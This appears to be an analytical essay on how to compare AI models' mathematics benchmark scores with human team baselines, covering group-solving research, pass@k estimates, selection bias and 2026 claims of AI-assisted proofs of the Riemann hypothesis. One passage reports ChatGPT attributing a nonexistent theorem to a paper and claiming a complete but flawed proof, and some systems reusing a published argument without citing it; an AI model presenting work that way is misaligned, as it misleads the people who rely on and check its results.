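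In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) used this formula to reinterpret an experiment that Shaw had run some twenty years earlier. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. One puzzle was to get three jealous husbands and their wives across a river. Three of the 21 individuals solved it (14%), as did three of the five groups (60%). Shaw thought discussion had helped the groups, but the formula predicts 46% for groups of four even if discussion doesn't help. With only five groups, chance alone would produce a larger gap about 38% of the time. The formula also came close on a puzzle about moving discs, where it predicted 33% and the groups scored 40%. It failed on a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, which three groups solved but no individual did.

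A team can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone if different members can do different parts of it. Lorge and Solomon's other model divides a problem into stages, and the team succeeds if each stage can be done by at least one member. In their example, 15% of people can do both stages of the river puzzle, 15% can do only the first and 15% only the second. Groups of four then succeed 61% of the time, compared with 48% if one member has to do both stages. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the close match is not evidence for the model. Combining members' abilities should still matter for research-level problems. Contributors told Son and colleagues that writing a Challenge problem for Soohak increasingly meant combining ideas from several specialised papers.

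Neither Epoch nor Son and colleagues tested people working alone, so it is unclear how much their teams gained from working together. Epoch's average team had four or five members and solved 4.4 problems, or about one per person. A lone participant would have started with the easiest problems and might have solved one or two. Epoch's 19% is therefore probably higher than a single mathematician in the study would have scored.

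### When real teams beat the model or fall short of it

A team does as well as the simple model predicts only if a member who has the right answer convinces the others. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that it best describes groups working on problems with a demonstrably correct answer. The paper also cites Laughlin and Ellis's condition that the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

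In one experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 42 students answered three misleading arithmetic puzzles and, after each one, read another student's argument. Students who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 45% of the time when the argument supported it. No student who had been right switched to a wrong answer. But good arguments don't always persuade people. In an earlier study that Trouche and colleagues describe, the more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

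The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that teams matched the truth-wins model, in which a team succeeds if any member has the right answer, on some tasks and fell short of it on others. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) gave 501 high school students two tests individually, then retested many of them in groups of four. The groups matched the model on a word-association test. On a test of general mental ability, groups with only one correct member fell short because that member faced strong pressure to conform. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four looking for a hidden rule did only as well as the second-best of four people working alone. In a second experiment, with more evidence and more time, the groups matched the best individual.

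Teams can also beat the model. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing equations and getting the answers in letters. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. This is the right comparison because it removes the advantage of having more people. Groups of five did no better than groups of three.

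*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) used the same task. Its ten groups of three needed 6.7 attempts on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals. The groups of three seem to have checked their work more carefully, since only 20% repeated an equation that gave no new information, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay et al., 2021) likewise found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones.

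In all these experiments, the participants could follow one another's reasoning, but in research-level mathematics a topologist may need hours to explain an argument to someone from another field. Suppose a topologist has a 30% chance of solving a topology problem and each of her four teammates from other fields has a 1% chance. By the simple model, the team's chance is 33%, hardly better than the topologist's alone. A team of five such topologists would have an 83% chance.

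A test with problems from many fields needs mixed teams, and the teams must be larger if each one is to cover every field. If each problem goes only to specialists in its field, Laughlin's result suggests that teams of three may be enough. Forty participants would then make thirteen teams instead of eight teams of five, and the average team score would be more precise.

### Cross-checking and internal competition

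Son and colleagues report that one Soohak team, Team B, divided up the work and cross-checked its answers, and gave 30 right answers and eight wrong ones (79% right). Another, Team C, worked in parallel and competed internally, and gave 25 right answers and 19 wrong ones (57% right).

Cross-checking is a plausible explanation, since a second person can catch a slip or a misread question. It also takes time, and Son and colleagues describe the choice of strategy as a trade-off between throughput and accuracy. But team B had both more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

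Results from two teams can't show which strategy is better. The teams chose their own strategies and had different members, so either the strategy or the membership could explain the gap. Team B may also have picked easier problems, or team C may have been more willing to guess, since wrong answers weren't penalised. A proper test would assign strategies at random. If similar teams' scores had a standard deviation of five problems, an organiser would need about 16 teams per strategy for an 80% chance of detecting a five-problem difference. That means 160 people and, at Soohak's rate of pay, about $54,000. Having every team use both strategies, each on a random half of the problems, would be cheaper because differences in ability between teams would cancel out.

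### Why eight teams solved only 35%

The organiser can publish the teams' average score, the best team's score or their combined score. In Epoch's competition, these were 19%, about 26% and 35%.

The combined score depends on how much the teams overlap in the problems they solve. If eight teams each had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the probability that all of them would miss a given problem would be 0.81^8, or about 0.19. Together they would solve about 81% of the problems, or 19 of the 23, whereas Epoch's teams together solved eight.

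The independent calculation goes wrong because it treats every problem as equally hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives a formula that allows for differences in difficulty. Applied to teams, it is

combined score = 1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

where *p*ᵢ is a team's chance of solving problem *i*, *k* is the number of teams, and the average is over all the problems. The result is never higher than the plain calculation gives, and it is much lower when many problems are nearly hopeless.

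Epoch's teams gave about 35 correct answers, all on the same eight problems. On those eight, a team succeeded about 55% of the time. If every team had a 55% chance on each of them and no chance on the other fifteen, the combined score would grow like this:

| Number of teams | 19% chance on every problem | 55% chance on eight problems, none on fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 34% | 28% |
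| 4 | 57% | 33% |
| 8 | 81% | 35% |
| 16 | 97% | 35% |

In the last column, where the problems are uneven in difficulty, teams after the fourth add almost nothing to the combined score because they mostly solve problems that an earlier team already solved.

The real division was probably less sharp. Six of the eight solved problems required no more than an undergraduate background, and these account for roughly 32 of the 35 correct answers. The other two had about three correct answers between them, so one or two teams solved each. If each team has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all eight will miss it 43% of the time. The fifteen unsolved problems may therefore include some that a ninth or tenth team would have solved, along with faulty problems and some that were too hard for an afternoon. The teams may also have skipped the same problems because they looked hard.

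*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a language model's gains from many extra attempts likewise depend on how many problems it has a small chance of solving. Epoch AI looked for such problems by running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had missed in all 32 earlier runs. GPT-5 solved none of them. Organisers could not run the same check on humans, because it would require a hundred more teams.

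The Soohak teams also solved many of the same problems, even though Son and colleagues had chosen them for their different backgrounds. If teams B and C had solved problems independently of each other, they would have been expected to solve 58% of the test between them. All five teams together solved 51%, and the other four added only ten problems to team B's 30. AI models show a similar pattern. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of writing advanced mathematics in the proof language Lean, nine models attempted 341 tasks. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved any of another 59.

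### Which model score matches which human score

A fair comparison gives people and the model the same number of attempts:

| Human score | Matching model score |
|---|---|
| Team average | Pass@1, preferably averaged over several runs |
| Best of eight teams | Best of eight runs |
| Combined score of eight teams | Pass@8 |

Epoch AI made the same point when it likened the teams' combined score to "something like a 'pass@8'". However, it gave o4-mini only one attempt at the 23 problems, so there is no pass@8 score for the model to compare with the teams' combined score.

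Results from other models allow a rough estimate of how much o4-mini would have gained from eight attempts. On Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 29% with one attempt and 43% with eight, while ChatGPT Agent went from 27% to 45%, so their scores rose by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. Combining the eight teams' results raised the human score by a slightly larger factor, 1.8, perhaps because the teams differed more from one another than a model's repeated attempts do. If o4-mini had improved as much as the other two models, it would have solved seven or eight of the competition's problems, about as many as the teams together. It may have had less room to improve, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini. But the teams solved eight problems to o4-mini's five partly because they had eight attempts and it had one.

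Son and colleagues' headline comparison has the same mismatch, because it compares five teams' combined score with a single attempt by each model. This puts the models at a disadvantage, which makes Gemini-3-Pro's lead over the teams more convincing. A model that scored between team B's 38% and the combined 51% might have beaten the combined score if it had been given five attempts.

Testers usually estimate pass@k from more than *k* runs, because a single set of *k* runs is subject to luck. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a small benchmark of research-level problems, used 100 runs per problem. If a model solves a problem in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimate of its pass@k on that problem is

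1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* all failed. The formula works equally well for teams. If two of eight teams solved a problem, the chance that four teams drawn at random include at least one of them is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Averaging such figures over all the problems gives the expected combined score of four teams. An organiser can thus compare one, two, four and eight teams with a model's pass@1, pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8, using the results of a single competition.

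A combined score can include more right answers than anyone could have submitted. If three teams submit different answers to a problem and one is right, the combined score counts the problem as solved, even though the teams couldn't have told which answer was right. Pass@k scores a model's repeated attempts in the same way. Unlike separate teams, members of one team can argue about an answer before they submit it, so Epoch's 35% is not the score that one team of forty people would have reached.

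### Expertise that single teams lacked

Even with the same number of attempts, the combined score and pass@8 are not fully equivalent, because a model has the same knowledge on every attempt, while different teams have different experts. The combined score therefore fills gaps in single teams' expertise as well as giving people several attempts. Epoch AI meant its estimate of 20% to 30%, which is between the average and the combined score, to allow for both effects.

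An organiser can separate the two effects by counting, for each problem, only the teams with an expert in its field. Suppose three of eight teams include a topologist, and one of those three is the only team to solve a topology problem. The problem adds 0.125 points to the team average and a full point to the combined score, while the success rate among teams with a topologist is 33%. The average of these rates over all problems is an estimate of the score of a team with every kind of expert, though it will be imprecise if only two or three teams qualify for each problem.

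Epoch's published figures allow a rougher version of this calculation. The average team solved about four problems that required no more than an undergraduate background. Across all eight teams, only two of the more advanced problems were solved. If a team with every kind of expert solved those two as well, it would reach about six out of 23, or 26%. To reach 30%, it would have to do better on the undergraduate-background problems or solve some that all eight teams missed. The latter is possible because some of the advanced problems may have had only one or two experts working on them.

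### Picking the best team afterwards

The best team's score is biased upwards, though it may seem a natural compromise between the average and the combined score. Even if all the teams are equally good, the luckiest will score above the average. Suppose each of Epoch's eight teams had a 55% chance of solving each of the eight solvable problems. A team would solve 4.4 problems on average, but the best of the eight would solve about 6.3. The top of the teams' usual range was six, so luck alone could explain the best score. On another similar test, the same team's expected score could be as low as the average.

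This bias grows with the number of teams and is worse when the test has few problems. It also affects the score of Soohak's best team, because Son and colleagues identified team B as the strongest of five only after seeing the results. An organiser can avoid the bias by naming the reference team before the test, or by using half the problems to pick the best team and publishing its score on the other half. The same applies to a model that a tester picks from a long list because it scored highest.

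## Deciding whether a result is superhuman

People who call a model superhuman at mathematics may mean that it outscored an average team in an afternoon, or that it proved something no mathematician could. A model can do one without the other, so anyone who uses the word should say which people the model beat and under what conditions.

### From the average team to the whole profession

Five human standards come up most often, listed here from the lowest to the highest:

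| The model does better than | What a tester needs to know | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The average team in an afternoon | The team average | o4-mini led by 0.6 of a problem in Epoch's competition |
| The best team in an afternoon | The score of a team chosen before the test | Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 Soohak problems and team B solved 30 |
| All the teams combined | The combined score, with equal numbers of attempts | Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 and the five teams together solved 40 |
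| A specialist with weeks to work | Scores of matched specialists who did not write the problems | Authors' accounts of how long their own problems took |
| The whole profession | What mathematicians have tried and failed to prove | Solutions to long-standing open problems |

A model that beats the combined score has also beaten the best team and the average team, because the combined score can't be lower than either. But meeting one of the two highest standards doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. For example, a model may help settle a famous conjecture and still fail a problem that a good doctoral student could solve in two weeks.

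A model that beats mathematicians on one of speed, cost, breadth or reliability may not beat them on the others. It can be faster than any mathematician on the problems it solves but solve fewer problems overall, or solve more problems but be less reliable. Soohak's team B gave 38 answers, of which 79% were right. If Gemini-3-Pro answered all 79 problems, only 61% of its answers were right, so any single answer was more likely to be right if it came from team B.

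*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, gives the best-known formal definition of "superhuman". It ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. A "virtuoso" system is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Comparisons with Epoch's forty participants or Soohak's 25 could not establish that a system is superhuman, because most of the world's best mathematicians did not take part.

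A model can also outperform every individual human without outperforming all humans together. Suppose fifty mathematicians write two problems each for a benchmark of 100. Each can solve her own two and about 10% of the others, so she scores about 12%. A model that scores 60% beats every one of them and is superhuman by the DeepMind definition, at least within this group. But the fifty together would score 100%. In a subject as specialised as mathematics, this gap between the best individual and the whole group is very large.

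### How the choice of problems fixes the human score

If the human baseline is the whole profession with unlimited time, the score depends on the mix of solved and open problems and doesn't measure how good mathematicians are. On solved problems, the human score is close to 100% because the problem authors' own solutions count, and a model can at best equal it. On open problems, the human score is zero on the day the test begins because nobody has solved them, so a model with a single correct solution is ahead. A benchmark with fifty solved problems and fifty open ones would therefore have a human score of about 50% without anybody being tested.

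A human score of zero is also weak evidence of what people can do unless they have tried the problem. Sucharit Sarkar contributed a topology problem to the second round of First Proof. In a statement that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Sarkar recalls that he and his co-authors took about an hour to prove one property of the object they had defined. They then spent two or three hours failing to prove a stronger one, looked for a counterexample instead, and found it immediately. Until then, the question was open and the human score on it was zero. A model that answered it first would have outscored every mathematician on a question that three people could settle in three or four hours.

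Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of superhuman ability when people have tried harder to solve it. Anyone who reports a solution should say who had worked on the problem, for how long and how recently. This is easy for a conjecture that generations of number theorists have attacked, but if the problem appeared in the last paragraph of a 2011 paper, they may have to ask whoever posed it whether anyone ever tried it.

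The reference group is also changing, because a growing share of mathematicians' output comes from people who use AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November 2026, about half of all new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Anyone claiming that a model is ahead of "mathematicians" therefore needs to specify whether those mathematicians may use AI.

### When models passed the FrontierMath baseline

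Epoch forecast in 2025 that AI would probably be unambiguously ahead of humans on FrontierMath by the end of that year, if Epoch's rough estimate of 30% to 50% for the human score was right.

When models passed 30% depends on who ran the test. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini-high in early 2025, before Epoch held its competition. In Epoch's tests on the uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5 still fell short at 29%, and GPT-5.4 Pro set the record of 50% in early 2026.

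Whether the forecast came true depends more on the estimate of human ability than on the models' scores. If "unambiguously" means above the top of the human range, the forecast was wrong, though not by much. A record of 50% in 2026 implies that no model had exceeded 50% in Epoch's tests by the end of 2025, and even GPT-5.4 Pro only matched the top of the range. However, if Epoch's adjustment inflated the human range as much as it did o4-mini's score, GPT-5 was already above the real range in 2025.

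The lower standards are easier to judge. o4-mini roughly matched the average team on the competition's 23 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's solve rate on the full benchmark was about 2.6 times o4-mini's, so GPT-5.4 Pro would almost certainly have beaten the average team. It would have needed to solve nine of the 23 to beat all eight teams together, which also seems likely despite the faulty problems. Both conclusions are extrapolated from the full benchmark to the competition problems.

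Superhuman performance is harder to judge on Tier 4 or the corrected benchmark, because the competition included no Tier 4 problems and took place more than a year before Epoch AI released the corrections. Even a model score close to 100% on either set has no comparable result from that competition.

### First Proof's second round

The remaining standard, short of outperforming the whole profession, is outperforming a specialist who has weeks to work on a problem. First Proof's second round, in June 2026, comes closest to testing this, because the problems came from research and the authors described how much work the problems had taken.

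Abouzaid and colleagues admitted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return written proofs of up to 12 pages, with no human help and no limit on tokens. The authors' own proofs were at most eight pages long. Expert referees graded the proofs as they would journal submissions, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If referees were unsure how serious a mathematical gap was, the organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it unchecked.

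ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that combines several companies' models, solved six problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself solved five, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, also solved five, and a system from Princeton solved one. Together the four solved seven different problems.

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as "six or seven" and ChatGPT's as four to five, because some solutions were close to the boundary for minor revisions. ProofCouncil's score is also uncertain because errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from submitting anything for the sixth problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main component, solved that problem flawlessly, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have done the same.

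The headline that people had outperformed AI in this round depended on the authors' guaranteed score of ten out of ten. The authors also had unlimited time, and a referee read each of their solutions before the test, after which some authors made revisions. The systems had one day and one try. On the third problem, which asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, the authors had only a partial answer, and ProofCouncil passed with a different one.

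The authors' accounts of their own work are more useful than the ten out of ten. Seven of the ten gave some indication of time:

| Field of the problem | Time, according to the authors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong doctoral student | 0 of 4 |
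| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months for two people | 2 of 3 |
| Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the original version | 3 of 4 |

Human time is not a good guide to difficulty for AI, since the systems do not do worse further down the table. Two systems gave flawless proofs of a result that came out of months of serious effort by two specialists, while all four failed on a problem that a good doctoral student should manage in a few weeks. All four also failed on a matroid problem (not in the table) that its authors expected an advanced graduate student to solve. An average over ten problems hides the fact that a model can evidently be ahead of specialists with months to work on one problem and behind a student on the next.

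The longest times in the table can overstate the difficulty of the problems that the systems received. The 4 to 5 months of work on lattices covered several attempts at a larger conjecture, so only part of that time went into the problem in the test. The geometry problem is a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz proved after about four years of intermittent work. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. All three successful systems followed his published argument, and two of them did not cite it. Their success is therefore best compared with that of a good graduate student who knew the proof. Comparing it with the four years spent on the original would make it seem far more impressive.

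ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was far faster and cheaper per attempt than any specialist. It took 5.8 hours on nine of the problems, or about 39 minutes each, and all ten cost $117. The flawless lattice proof cost $11, which a participant in the Soohak test earned in under nine minutes. ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT and produced one more accepted proof. ChatGPT's five accepted proofs were also in five different fields, and few mathematicians could do research-level work in all of them.

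Half of ChatGPT's solutions failed, and some of the failed ones looked correct. On the metric geometry problem, it deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. On the stochastic equations problem, it claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result at the crucial step, and the organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

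Checking is therefore a large part of the cost. If all thirty referees worked two eight-hour days at Soohak's rate of pay, their time was worth about $36,000, or more than $900 for each of the 39 solutions. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each to produce. Human proofs need referees too, but specialists have usually looked for gaps in a proof before submitting it. By the third round, in October, the best system was solving nine of ten problems, so the effort wasted on checking incorrect proofs may be shrinking quickly.

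### Open problems since the summer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results on open problems (706, by Understanding AI's count). The best known is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through this proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

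A large number of solved problems is good evidence that a model can do things mathematicians had not done, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems the model attempted. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, in which all the attempts together settled five of 68 conjectures, is more informative about success rates even though its total is much smaller.

OpenAI's papers also don't make clear how much people contributed to the results, and they list "OpenAI" as the only author. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one paper named no individual authors because it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI", which doesn't establish whether the model worked alone.

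The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that a certain function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers is zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean.

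A Lean proof needs two checks. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the previous ones. People then check that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier that resembles it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, did both within a day. In a joint statement that appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

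According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the statement in Alpöge's code is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The verifiers also ran several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

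Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The version Sutherland checked covers the Dirichlet L-functions, an important family, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the original hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflects the institute's rules more than any doubt about the proof, since they require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

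The evidence that the hypothesis is true is therefore very strong, but the evidence that Claude is superhuman is weaker because Claude did not work alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations.

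Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since childhood and had a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. Other researchers therefore can't test how much his guidance mattered by repeating the work with a less expert guide. For now, the result supports only the claim that one expert and Claude together did what the profession had failed to do in 167 years. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

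A person may also have nearly proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft proof of about 900 pages, after almost twelve years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it isn't ready for publication, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If the draft is correct, at least one person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the case for calling the AI-assisted proof superhuman will depend on speed. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks, not counting the years Alpöge had spent preparing.

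### What mathematicians disagree about

Some mathematicians now readily use the word "superhuman", or something close to it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember November 2026 as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

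How much a result shocks people depends on what they expected, however, and mathematicians had expected too little of the models. Only weeks earlier, Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) recalls that in May he still planned several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research. The size of the surprise therefore does not show how far ahead of people the models are.

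There is better evidence for narrower claims, especially about stamina. Mohammed Abouzaid told Howlett that in one First Proof problem, an AI system carried out a strategy that the authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Keating says the quasi-Riemann proof combines many ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Patience and a very large working memory can be enough to solve problems that have defeated specialists. It is unclear whether they also account for the Riemann proof, since few people can yet say how it works.

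The main objection is that the proof is so hard to understand. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By this definition, 17 million lines of code are not a proof. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of it. When he asked Claude to write the argument out in words, it produced 250,000 pages, which he called an unreadable travesty. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's own four-page summary "reads like it was written by an insane person".

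The complaint fairly describes the situation in late November, but it is less convincing as a limit on what AI can do. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann argument was not a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's definition when the company released it on 6 October, but it had presumably become one by 19 October, when experts had worked through it. Only people's understanding of the argument had changed. The same may happen with the Riemann hypothesis, though it will take longer. It seems more useful to say that Alpöge and Claude have established that the hypothesis is true but have not yet explained why, and to judge those two achievements separately.

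David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. Holmes said that a language model can't fulfil all of these roles. FrontierMath and Soohak mark only the final answer, so they give no credit for any of them. First Proof's referees commented on the writing and citations, and their reports often describe solutions that spent too long on routine steps and rushed the hardest one. But a correct and comprehensible solution passed even if it was badly written.

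Mathematical explanation could have its own human baseline. An organiser could take a recent proof that few people understand and ask a model and several specialists to each write ten pages on why it works. Other mathematicians would each read one version, without knowing who wrote it, and then answer questions about the argument or adapt it to a similar problem. The baseline would be the average result among readers of the specialists' versions.

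The choice of questions is harder to test. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. The famous results of 2026 provide little evidence, because people had posed the problems long before. An organiser could start by mixing conjectures from a model with conjectures from experienced doctoral supervisors, hiding their origin, and asking specialists which ones they would give to a student. This would show whose conjectures look promising to specialists, though it would take years to find out which ones prove fruitful.
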